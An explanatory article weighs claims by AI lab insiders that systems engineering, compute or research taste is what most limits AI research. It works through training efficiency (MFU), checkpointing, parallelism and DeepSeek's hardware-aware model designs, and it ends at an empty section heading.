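# Large-scale systems engineering as a bottleneck and a career skill in AI lab research

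## What Sholto Douglas and others have said about engineering in lab research

People at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, often say that their research is limited less by a lack of ideas than by a lack of engineers who can make very large training systems run fast, run reliably and support many experiments at once. The claim is usually attributed to Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models and later moved to Anthropic, and in particular to a podcast that Douglas recorded in March 2024 with Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken. Douglas said there that ideas were not the difficulty, but also that two other things limited the Gemini team more than engineering did.

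The popular version combines three claims that need not all be true: that ideas are plentiful, that engineers are the scarcest input to research, and that understanding systems makes someone a better researcher. If a lab has more ideas than it can test because it lacks chips, extra engineers could help very little. Knowledge of the hardware might make individual researchers much better even at a lab with more engineers than it needs.

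### What the work consists of

Labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. A training run is one complete attempt to train a model. Some runs are small and are only meant to test an idea. The largest use many thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs. Compute is the processing power a lab has for training, testing and running models. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and inference is running a model once it exists.

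Systems engineering here means building and maintaining the software and hardware that a lab's research runs on. It includes performance engineering, which is getting a model to use its accelerators more fully, and experiment infrastructure, which is the shared code, job schedulers, data pipelines and measurement tools that researchers use to run their tests. The people who build and run experiments often have the title of research engineer, though many labs don't firmly separate that role from a researcher's.

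In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Douglas to describe a working day. Douglas said that most of the job so far had been inference, with some pretraining work around it, and then described a cycle in which someone has an idea, tries it on a small model and then at larger and larger scales, and works out what went wrong. Douglas thought most people would be surprised by how much of the effort goes into working out what went wrong.

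Researchers start small because full-size models are expensive to train. A team can train a series of models of increasing size, plot how well each performs, and extend the curve to estimate a full-size model's performance. Douglas's example was OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which shows a row of dots with a smooth line through them. But nobody knows in advance whether a trend will hold. Some changes that help a small model hurt a large one, so the researcher has to guess from early results which ideas to test at a larger scale. Anthropic now has a team for this problem. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes its Science of Scaling group, under Ted Moskovitz, as working to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

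Cycle time is the time between having an idea and having a result that someone can interpret. Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas to test and at interpreting uncertain results.

### The 2024 exchange

Douglas found it really hard to narrow down a list of ideas using very imperfect information. He said, "It's not the difficulty in coming up with ideas," and many people at the lab kept long lists of things to try.

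Douglas described engineering as "a little bit" of the barrier. A code base that many researchers can use at once grows complicated, and a person working alone can move much faster. Douglas had heard that Alec Radford, who did much of OpenAI's pioneering work, mostly writes in a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results) and has someone else turn it into production code. Experiments also take time to run, so researchers pursue several lines of work in parallel and cannot give any of them full attention. But Douglas thought the most complex part was working out why an experiment had come out as it did. He considered performance work "comparatively easier", though it was harder in other respects because it involved a lot of difficult low-level engineering.

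Bricken agreed with much of this but put more emphasis on experimentation. Bricken's team works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and had far more ideas than it had tested. It needed the skill to run an experiment quickly, interpret the result and go on to the next. Bricken called that skill engineering, then added that a lot of it is research. Douglas also stressed speed. The best researchers Douglas had seen borrowed methods from several fields, understood systems, and could try experiments very fast. "Cycle time separates people," Douglas said. Douglas was describing what distinguishes strong researchers from the rest, although the remark gets quoted as if it were about hiring. It doesn't show whether labs have enough fast experimenters.

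A few minutes later, Patel asked whether a top researcher with enough AI coding assistants would just be a dramatically faster researcher. Douglas asked why, if the work needed more hands, labs couldn't scale up their research teams by hundreds or thousands of people, when such people were "definitely out there." He thought the team was "less, at the moment, bound by the sheer engineering work" than by compute to run experiments and by taste in choosing the right ones. Bricken immediately limited that claim to "the Gemini team." He said the interpretability team wanted to keep hiring talented engineers, and called the need for them "a big bottleneck for us."

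The popular claim that labs lack engineers more than anything else fits Bricken's remark better than Douglas's. Anyone who quotes Douglas in support of it has reversed the two speakers' positions.

Douglas's argument is decent evidence against a shortage of general programming labour, but it leaves open whether the lab was short of a rarer sort of engineer. Google had perhaps 180,000 to 200,000 employees, including a great many excellent programmers, and Gemini's research had not sped up in proportion. Douglas admitted that more people would help, and called the use of Google's engineers a very complex organisational problem. A later remark in the same conversation points to the rarer kind of shortage. Douglas said that effective research takes a deep understanding of how the machinery constrains the algorithms and how the algorithms shape what machinery to build, and that "very few people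 are comfortable fully bridging that gap."

Douglas spoke from experience. Knowing both sides let Douglas tell the pretraining team which designs would run well, and tell the chip designers what kinds of algorithm to expect in three years. In this account, the scarce resource is that combination of knowledge, which an organisation cannot get by reassigning a thousand competent programmers.

Bricken's team felt the shortage differently, probably because interpretability researchers mostly have to write their own tools for studying models. Bricken stressed that a bug can spoil an early result. If a researcher artificially strengthens one feature inside a model to see how the output changes, the answer may also depend on whether the measurement includes layer normalisation, a step that rescales numbers as they pass through the network. The researcher has to consider that possibility along with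 all the others. According to *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion at the company, the work gets harder as models grow because larger models need more intricate infrastructure for studying them as well as for training them.

### Stronger statements

Other people are better sources than Douglas for the view that engineers are what labs lack. The earliest is Andy Jones of Anthropic, who wrote in 2021 that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work. Jones said that Anthropic would have liked more researchers too, but that the shortage was specifically of engineers, and that several other safety organisations had told Jones the same.

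Jones's reasons were partly historical. Until OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people concerned about the safety of advanced AI could do little except reason about it. GPT-3 gave them a weak but real system that seemed likely to share some problems with its successors, so they could start running experiments. Those experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size, because the field had not needed that skill until about 18 months earlier.

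Jones also argued that large models had changed how research is done. Previously, researchers made a rough prototype and handed it to engineers to clean up. With large models, even the prototype takes serious engineering. Jones supported this with anecdotes from the time. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. One of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call one another, while some of its purest engineers had spent weeks studying learning curves.

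Jones's claim, though, concerned only safety research at a young company, just after the field had changed its methods. Jones also wanted "aligned" engineers, who cared about the risks of AI as well as being good at the job. A shortage of such engineers might reflect how few shared that concern in 2021 as much as a lack of skill.

Nick Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, described a different shortage in Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025). He said, in a paraphrase because the circulating transcripts are machine-made, that very few people can own the whole stack, from how the model should learn down to how bytes should move between machines. In Anthropic's early days, owning the whole stack meant writing its own software for training across many machines and its own tools for finding where the time went. The team was trying to raise model FLOPs utilization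 (MFU), the share of an accelerator's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations.

This is close to what Douglas had said about bridging systems and algorithms. Joseph had a wide view of the matter, since he was managing more than 40 people who worked on training Anthropic's models when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in May 2024. Yet he also told Y Combinator that people do not realise how far a shortage of chips limits AI research. Both statements can be true, because a skill can be very rare and valuable even if something else limits the pace of research more.

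Douglas returned to the subject in May 2025, by then at Anthropic. In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas told Patel that there was only a "relatively small pool of people" whom a lab could trust to own a model's end-to-end performance, meaning its speed and efficiency on the hardware. Many engineers can speed up one component, but far fewer can take responsibility for the whole. Douglas added that the work teaches intuitions about models that carry over to designing them. One of the colleagues whose thinking about model architecture Douglas most admired had come from programming GPU kernels, the small programs that run directly on the chip.

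In an interview that Robert Wiblin summarised in 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said his safety team used to ask what the ideal approach would be, but now struggles to get obviously useful things built into Gemini. Hundreds of constraints interact there, and one change can disrupt others unpredictably. This has raised the team's demand for software engineers relative to machine learning researchers. But the team's problem is working on a complicated product inside a complicated organisation, and someone who excels at speeding up training runs might not be the right person to solve it.

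### Who holds which claim

There is hardly any disagreement that ideas are abundant. Douglas and Bricken both said so outright, and Shah's account of the DeepMind team implies it. But according to Douglas's 2025 conversation, Noam Shazeer, a designer of model architectures whose taste Douglas rates very highly, reckons that about 5% of his own ideas work. If one of the best people in the field has that hit rate, most of the ideas on a long list will probably fail.

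Jones claimed that engineers are the scarcest input to safety research at Anthropic. Bricken called engineers "a big bottleneck" for interpretability but did not rank them against anything else, and Shah said something similar about implementation. In 2024, Douglas denied that engineers were the scarcest input for Gemini. Joseph, and Douglas in 2025, said that few people have a particular combination of skills, but neither said that this shortage slows research more than a shortage of compute does.

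Douglas argues most clearly that understanding systems improves research, and said so in both interviews. Jones and Joseph have said similar things, and Anthropic's hiring pages are consistent with this. In a mid-2025 version of its *Join the team* page, Anthropic wrote that the boundary between engineering and research "has dissolved", that engineers had contributed to all of its papers, often as first authors, and that all technical staff shared one job title. But it also wrote that the candidates it interviewed still fell into two distinct groups, one with engineering experience and one with research experience. If that is right, the two kinds of work have merged faster than candidates have gained experience in both, which would explain why Douglas and Joseph find the combination so rare.

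### How far to trust insiders on this

Most of these speakers do the work they describe, and several were recruiting for it. Jones was asking engineers to apply. Bricken was talking about hiring, and Douglas mentioned the small pool of trusted people while recommending performance engineering as a way to get a job. Anthropic has also advertised for this work, in a posting for a *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* to make sure that its frontier models "train reliably, efficiently, and at scale".

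The testimony may still be true, since labs advertise because they want the people. But a vacancy shows only that the lab expects one more engineer to be worth the salary. A bottleneck, in the strict sense, is the input whose increase would speed research up most with the others held fixed, so finding it requires comparing the effects of an extra engineer, extra chips and better judgement. Of the people above, only Douglas made that comparison explicitly, and he ranked engineering behind both compute and taste. His ranking carries some extra weight because he specialised in systems, and putting engineering first would have been more flattering to him. It is still one person's impression of one team, at a company where every team would like more chips.

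Insiders are more reliable on what the work is like: how often ideas fail, how long it takes to understand a failure, and which colleagues get things done. Their accounts of the link between systems knowledge and good research still call for some caution, because podcasts don't invite people who understood the hardware just as well but whose research failed. Douglas credits systems knowledge for part of his very successful career, and Patel invited him because of that success.

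Some of these statements are also more dated than others. In March 2024 Bricken could get Claude, Anthropic's model, to write only small modules of the team's code. Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026) reports a later conversation in which Douglas recalled writing code line by line only 18 months before, and said that models could now do one or two days of work on their own. Much of the work that Jones wanted done in 2021, and Bricken in 2024, was of that kind.

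## How systems engineering changes the amount and kind of research a lab can do

Engineers can make a training run finish sooner and stop less often, and can shorten the wait between an idea and its result. Knowing the hardware also changes which models are worth trying to build. Simple arithmetic can show how large some of these effects are.

### Compute efficiency

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for every parameter (a number that the model learns) and every token (a short piece of text) in the training data. The derivation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is short. Using a parameter once takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust it afterwards takes about twice as much work again. A model with N parameters and D training tokens therefore needs about 6ND operations, which gives:

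training time = 6ND / (number of accelerators × peak speed × MFU)

MFU is the share of the accelerators' combined peak speed that the model's own calculations use. Engineers measure it by multiplying tokens per second by the operations each token needs, then dividing by that peak speed.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. On 16,000 accelerators that can each do 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the run takes 15.2 days at 30% MFU and 11.4 days at 40%. A lab that stayed at 30% would need about 5,300 more accelerators, a third more, to finish in 11.4 days. The Chinese lab DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for a similar chip in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At that price, better code that raises MFU from 30% to 40% saves about $2.9 million on this run.

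MFU stays well below 100% because accelerators spend a lot of time waiting for data from their own memory or from other accelerators. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), a GPU's utilization reading may stay high while this waiting lowers MFU, so an engineer who checks only that reading can miss the problem.

Recent figures vary widely. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reported 43.7% for a model that DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800 GPUs. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which covers a set of Turkish legal models, reported about 19 to 21% on up to 400 H100s.

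An MFU figure depends partly on how a team calculates it, so these numbers don't establish that DeepSeek was twice as efficient as the Mecellem team. DeepSeek's 43.7% includes attention calculations between each token and the tokens after it, which the model never uses. Without them, the figure is 38.9%, according to Zhao and colleagues. Counting only six operations for each parameter that a token uses would lower it to about 35%. DeepSeek also did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers but calculated MFU against the hardware's 16-bit peak, which is half the theoretical 8-bit peak. With 4-bit numbers, the same convention can give an MFU above 100%, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) acknowledges.

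Even the MFU formula in a lab's own software can be misleading. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GPUs whose MFU rose from 26% to 33% when engineers changed the formula, although the run got no faster. The software had been discarding intermediate results to save memory and recalculating them later, and the new formula counted that repeated work. A strict definition of MFU excludes repeated work because it isn't progress, so 26% was arguably the better figure.

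Comparing earlier and later stages of the same run avoids most of these problems. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two large pretraining runs that began with a plain version of the code, which engineers kept improving while the models trained. MFU rose by a factor of 1.25 in the first run and 1.58 in the second. The second gain is larger than the jump from 30% to 40%, and it required no extra GPUs.

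### Distributed systems

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The usual training method also keeps running records for every parameter, which need about six times as much memory as the parameters. The total is close to 1,000 gigabytes. A typical GPU in ByteDance's clusters has 80 gigabytes, so engineers have to spread the model over many GPUs.

In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and works on different text, and the groups combine their results after every step. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different accelerators, each of which passes its output to the next. Tensor parallelism divides the large multiplications inside a single layer among accelerators. Some models have many alternative blocks, called experts, within a layer and use only a few for each token. Expert parallelism puts the experts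 on different accelerators. Large runs usually combine several of these methods.

All these forms of parallelism make accelerators wait for one another. In data parallelism, every group waits for the slowest one. In a pipeline, the last accelerators sit idle until the first ones have finished some work, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts this idle time, or bubble, at 15 to 25% for a four-stage pipeline. Tensor parallelism requires an exchange of data within every layer, so it works well only over very fast links. Expert parallelism requires sending tokens to their experts and back.

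DeepSeek's model sent so many tokens between machines that communication took about as long as calculation, so without some remedy the GPUs might have spent half their time waiting. The company's engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that sends the data for one part of the work while the GPUs calculate another. They also avoided tensor parallelism during training, because their H800 GPUs had much slower links within each machine than H100s do (400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, to comply with regulations). Zhao and colleagues reported that a training step took 19.9 seconds, of which the GPUs spent 2.1 seconds, or about 10%, waiting in the pipeline (the "bubble").

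Large training runs also break down often. Every accelerator takes part in every step, so a fault in one can stop thousands. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, the run was interrupted about 466 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours.

To avoid starting again from nothing, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the run can resume. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means losing more work when something fails. Suppose that a save stops training for S seconds, that saves come T seconds apart, and that a failure comes every M seconds on average. A failure will typically strike halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is about S/T + T/2M. This is smallest when:

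T ≈ √(2 × S × M)

If a run fails every three hours and each save takes 60 seconds, the best interval between saves is 19 minutes and the run loses about 10.5% of its time. If engineers cut the save to 6 seconds, the best interval falls to 6 minutes and the loss to about 3.3%, which shortens the 15-day run above by roughly a day. The formula leaves out the time to find a fault and restart.

ByteDance has almost eliminated the training time lost to saving a model's state. Its software copies that state into ordinary computer memory and onto other machines while the GPUs keep working. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, each save delayed training by 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a common older method. The company could save after every step and lose less than 1% of its training speed.

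Finding the fault is now the harder part. Most failures come with an error message, and Wan and colleagues report that locating the cause of those takes 2 to 15 minutes. But in about one in ten incidents the job hung, and the team once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing a hang by hand. In another case, a GPU produced wrong answers without any error message, and identifying it took over eight hours of testing. ByteDance's current system removes the whole group of suspect machines, replaces them with spares that are already running, and leaves the diagnosis for later. By the company's own measurement, one three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training.

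Engineers caused some of these problems. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, ByteDance traced 62 crashes to illegal memory access, and mistakes in its own code caused 41 of them. Of the two long runs, the mixture-of-experts run gained more speed but spent a smaller share of its time training, because its many custom optimisations led to more manual restarts and more rollbacks to earlier code. An engineer who only knows how to make code fast can therefore make a lab lose training time.

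### Designing the model around the hardware

DeepSeek was Douglas's main example of research that depends on understanding the hardware. Douglas told Patel in 2025 that DeepSeek's researchers "very clearly understand this dance" between hardware and algorithms, and cited their changes to attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones.

A language model generates one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in the KV cache. For each new token, the accelerator reads the cache from memory but does little arithmetic on it, so memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory can deliver data, limits how fast the model can generate text.

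DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the size of the cache by using a learned matrix to compress each token's representation into 512 numbers, which other learned matrices can turn into keys and values. Another 64 numbers carry the token's position, for a total of 576 per layer. Storing full keys and values for the model's 128 attention heads would take 32,768 numbers per layer. Over 61 layers, at two bytes a number, the compressed cache comes to about 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B uses 516 kilobytes per token, even though its attention heads already share keys and values to save memory. For a text of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek's cache takes about 7 gigabytes and Llama's takes about 52.

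Douglas described this as using more arithmetic to save memory bandwidth. DeepSeek's papers support him, and Zhao and colleagues give the memory limit as their reason for the design. Douglas's account of what came next has weaker support. He said that DeepSeek could use arithmetic freely because its H800s had plenty of it. It then moved to sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the cache, because, he said, export controls meant it would have fewer such chips. In its abstract, *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) justifies the method by the heavy computation that attention over long texts requires, and does not mention export controls. The documented influence of regulation on DeepSeek's model came through the H800's slow links, which were part of the reason DeepSeek's researchers grouped the experts by machine and let each token use experts on at most four machines.

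Douglas's other example was load balancing. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most layers, and a router picks eight of them for each token, alongside one that every token uses. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, the accelerators holding those experts fall behind and the rest wait. The rarely used experts also learn too little. Researchers usually add an auxiliary loss, which penalizes uneven use, to the error that training minimizes. But a penalty strong enough to even out the load also interferes with the model's main task of learning to predict text, which makes the model worse.

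Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced the penalty with a bias for each expert, a number the router adds to that expert's score when choosing which experts to use. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, while the original score still determines how much each one contributes. In a test on a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert's load fell from 72% above average to 4% above. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 9.56 to 9.50. A test on a model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

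With this method, DeepSeek-V3 kept only a very small auxiliary loss, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, so Douglas was nearly right when he told Patel that DeepSeek no longer needed one. He also thought that DeepSeek had to change the biases during training, and it did so automatically at every step until the last 500 billion tokens.

The usual explanation for the improvement is less secure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a later test with 1 billion parameters, in which an auxiliary loss that balanced the load over a whole batch of texts reached the same error as the biases, 2.253. A loss that required balance within every text reached 2.258. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from letting experts specialise, rather than from removing the penalty. Patel suggested that one could find such a method just by trying things, and Douglas agreed that DeepSeek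 had probably tried many. The researchers knew what problem to solve because they understood the hardware, but they still needed experiments to find out which solution worked and why.

Hardware can also rule out an idea that does well in accuracy tests. DeepSeek devised a number format, LogFMT, to compress the data that GPUs send one another. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, it preserved accuracy better than standard 8-bit formats. But converting numbers to and from LogFMT could add 50 to 100% overhead to communication, so DeepSeek dropped it.

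Designs like these can become outdated when the machines change. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company kept the biases and the small auxiliary loss, but removed the limit on how many machines a token could use and redesigned how it split the model. The memory limit has lasted longer. Although V4's larger model needs only 10% as much cache as V3.2 for a million-token text, DeepSeek was still working on the problem in September 2026, when it subtitled *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) "Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression".

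### Experiment infrastructure and cycle time

Most experiments are much smaller than these runs, and for them the software around the model can matter as much as the model's speed. In Patel's *How to Build & Understand GPT-7's Mind*, another title for the March 2024 conversation, Douglas gave the example of Alec Radford's notebook, whose code had to suit only one person. In a shared code base, a change that helps one experiment can break someone else's, so people have to coordinate and test more.

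Working in a notebook also has drawbacks. If two researchers prepare their data or measure success differently, they can't easily tell whose idea was better. And someone has to rewrite a promising notebook before the idea can go into a large run, so Radford's arrangement only postponed the engineering until an idea had shown some promise. Good experiment infrastructure is meant to give many people that freedom at once, with common data and measurements but room to change the model without breaking other people's work.

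The gain from faster experiments depends on how often ideas fail. If each idea independently has the 5% success rate that Douglas attributed to Noam Shazeer, the chance of at least one success in n tests is 1 − 0.95^n. A researcher who gets a result every day instead of every three days could run thirty tests in a month instead of ten, which would raise that chance from 40% to 79%.

This assumes that the compute for the twenty extra tests exists. If a lab's accelerators are fully occupied, a better way of launching jobs will only lengthen the queue. Raising MFU from 30% to 40% would make room for about thirteen tests instead of ten, giving a 49% chance of at least one success. So performance engineering can still help a lab that is short of chips, but much less than going from ten tests to thirty would.

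Restarts take time too. At ByteDance, deliberate restarts to change code or data made up 17% of all training incidents over three months. On 16,384 GPUs, putting the whole job back in the queue after a code change took 768 seconds, or about 3,500 GPU-hours of waiting. A system that updates the code in place cut the wait to 65 seconds.

More tests are useful only if researchers can trust the results. If a lab tests thirty ideas and 5% of them work, it should expect about 1.5 real successes and 28.5 failures. If chance or a bug makes one failure in twenty look like a success, the lab will get nearly as many false successes as real ones. Bugs can also make good ideas look like failures, and these errors are harder to notice because few people retry an idea that has failed.

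DeepSeek documented a software fault that could reasonably have led a team relying on default settings to conclude that 8-bit training doesn't work. Its engineers found that, in 8-bit training, the H800 chip kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up long lists of products. In a test with lists of 4,096 products, the result was off by as much as 2%. Several software frameworks used this way of adding by default, which DeepSeek said severely limited training accuracy. Its engineers worked around the problem by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. With this and other changes, the error of 8-bit training came within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training in tests on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

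## Whether compute, judgement or new ideas are scarcer than engineering

Much of the engineering described above has the same effect as adding accelerators, so a lab that is short of compute may also be short of engineers who could make its compute go further. Likewise, before ranking judgement or new ideas as scarcer than engineering, one has to ask how much of the shortage engineers could relieve.

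### Compute

Patel asked Douglas, who in 2024 put compute and taste ahead of engineering for the Gemini team, how much more effective he would be with ten times as many chips for experiments. Douglas said the Gemini program would probably be "maybe five times faster". He compared AI research to biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow before they learn anything.

Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, apparently by dividing five by ten. Economists usually mean the exponent a in a formula like this one:

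research speed ∝ compute^a

Engineers can relieve part of the compute shortage by raising MFU, the share of the accelerators' peak speed that a model uses. Suppose research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power a, and ten times the compute makes research five times faster. Then a is about 0.70, and doubling the compute would make research 62% faster. Raising MFU from 30% to 40% gives a lab a third more usable compute, which would make research about 22% faster.

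Suppose also that doubling both the compute and the research staff would exactly double the speed of research. The exponent for staff is then about 0.30, and doubling the staff alone would speed research up by 23%. On these assumptions, a few engineers who can raise MFU by ten points would speed research up about as much as doubling the whole staff. That would explain how a lab could have little use for another thousand programmers and still compete fiercely for a handful of performance engineers.

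But Douglas was guessing about compute, and he gave no figure for staff. Others use quite different exponents. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives research labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. In that model, doubling labour speeds up research by 46%, doubling compute speeds it up by 37%, and the same MFU improvement as before speeds it up by only 14%. Greenblatt's numbers therefore make labour the bottleneck, rather than compute as Douglas's guess implies.

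Efficiency gains also have a limit, because MFU can't go above 100%, while a lab with enough money can keep buying chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's usable compute grew as fast as its spending, it would increase by a third every two and a half months, the same gain as raising MFU from 30% to 40%. At that level of spending, though, a 1% efficiency gain is worth roughly $100 million a quarter.

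A lab can also move compute into research from elsewhere. When Patel asked why labs didn't already do this if experiments were so valuable, Douglas replied that every pretraining team has to divide its compute between research and scaling up its best design so far. The big runs are partly research too, because some problems appear only at full size.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

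The formulas above assume that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, which may not be true. Researchers with few chips can design experiments more carefully and choose among them better, but they still need some compute to run them.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose both count equally at first, and a lab then gets ten times as much labour but no more compute. Research becomes 3.2 times faster if σ is 1, 1.8 times faster if σ is 0.5, and no faster if σ is 0.

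The economist Parker Whitfill and a co-author estimated σ from data on hiring and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible answers. When they measured compute by the amount of calculation it could do, σ was 2.58, which would make research 4.6 times faster in the example above. When they measured it by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but zero is well within the estimate's margin of error.

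The two results differ because calculations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive, since growing models needed more calculation per experiment. Wages changed much less than either price. Labs bought far more calculations per researcher, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. But they also paid more for large experiments instead of replacing them with more staff, as one would expect if research needs both.

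Whitfill and the co-author preferred the second version and became somewhat more confident that compute could be a serious bottleneck. However, the data are weak, because they knew how one lab had split its compute between research and training in one year and applied that ratio to every lab and year. This comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed, which makes the second estimate especially fragile. In a later research note for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham judged that the evidence for a bottleneck in compute, data or experiments was not overwhelming.

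Whitfill's model also treats all research labour as the same, a problem that better data on total headcount would not fix. An engineer who halves the compute needed for a large experiment lets the lab run twice as many, which has the same effect as adding compute. A colleague who thinks of more experiments only adds to those waiting to be run. If σ is close to zero, the engineer's work is extremely valuable and the colleague's is almost useless, but the model counts each person as one unit of labour.

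### Research taste

Good judgement also saves compute. If a researcher's choices succeed 10% of the time instead of 5%, the chance of at least one success in ten tests rises from 40% to 65%, about the same as running twenty tests at the old rate. Better judgement can therefore help as much as faster experiments, and the gains from the two multiply.

Douglas thought that "ruthless prioritization" distinguished much of the best research. He had seen people arrive from an academic speciality and keep applying its methods, while the most effective researchers worked backwards from the problem. But Bricken saw the field as something like greedy evolution, with everyone trying changes to existing designs and keeping what works. If Bricken is right, even good researchers can't predict very well which changes will work, and a lab gains more from testing quickly than from choosing well.

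When people in AI safety debated this in early 2025, those who thought taste and compute were scarcer than engineering pointed to the cost of large runs. Results from small experiments may not hold in large runs, so a lab that picks the wrong trick can waste a run costing millions of dollars. Only a few senior people can make that choice. Ten times as many small results might help them a bit, but they would still have to decide which to believe. Those who held this view also agreed with Douglas that labs short of engineers would have hired more.

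Others argued that engineering makes up most of the labour in AI research, that plenty of researchers have decent taste, and that labs seem to want fast engineers about as much as they want research scientists. They also rejected the argument from hiring, because a new employee has to learn the code base and coordinate with everyone else, whereas an existing employee who works ten times faster does not. Labs might therefore benefit enormously if their existing engineers worked ten times faster, even if they had no use for ten times as many engineers.

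The evidence on whether results from small models carry over to large ones is mixed. When researchers have compared old and new training methods at several sizes, the new methods have generally won at small sizes as well, so small experiments can't be as misleading as the pessimists suggest. But those comparisons include only methods that labs kept, so they can't show how many promising ones labs dropped. Some important ideas also could not have worked in a small model. For example, training a model by rewarding correct answers to hard problems requires a model that sometimes gets them right.

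One of the better arguments for taste is also an argument for engineering. A new trick has to work alongside all the others already in the training system. One trick might need the model's internal numbers in a particular format, while another speeds up training by always keeping them in a different one. Deciding which to drop, or how to combine them, takes both research judgement and detailed knowledge of the system. Douglas and Joseph called this combination rare, so some of what people call a shortage of taste is a shortage of researchers who understand systems.

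### New ideas

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in 2023 that coming up with new ideas was "a modest part of the work". Understanding results mattered more to him, which meant working out why a neural network had done something unexpected and what to try next. Douglas described his own work very similarly a year later.

By November 2025 Sutskever had left to run a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and he gave Patel a different account. He said that from about 2020 companies had all followed the same recipe, because adding compute and data reliably produced better models. He thought this period was ending and an age of research had returned, with much bigger computers, and said there were now more companies than ideas. He also pointed out that inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had taken only a few dozen 2017 GPUs.

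The two interviews can be reconciled. The long lists of ideas that Douglas described probably consist mostly of changes to a known recipe. Sutskever was asking in 2025 for something to replace part of the recipe, because he thought that models generalise much worse than people do. A lab can have thousands of ideas for changing the recipe and none for replacing part of it. "Ideas are plentiful" is therefore a fair description of daily work at a lab, but weak evidence about whether the field is short of fundamental ideas.

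Sutskever had a stake in this answer, since his company had far less compute than the largest labs and could compete only if ideas mattered more than scale. But he also told Patel that a lab needs both ideas and the ability to bring them to life, which takes compute and engineering. His example of the transformer supports a limited version of his argument, that a small team can discover something important with modest hardware. Turning that discovery into GPT-3 took thousands of times more computation and, as Jones said, a great deal of engineering.

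In July 2025 Elon Musk abolished the title "researcher" at his AI company, xAI, and declared that everyone there was an engineer. He called the word a relic of academia and said that it disguised a two-tier system. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that research and engineering have different methods and need different standards of success. He argued that a company that judges both by the same criteria risks preventing breakthroughs, which need long horizons and freedom from product deadlines. He cited Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC, which kept research separate from engineering.

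Musk can point to the engineers behind GPT-3, and LeCun to the transformer, which came from Google researchers who had considerable freedom from product work. Musk's policy makes sense for a lab whose next improvement depends on getting a known method to work at a larger scale. LeCun worried about the work such a lab would stop doing, and the effects of stopping it might not be visible for years. Neither argument shows that one kind of person is scarcer, since a lab might change its job titles for reasons of status or management.

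### Concepts in alignment research

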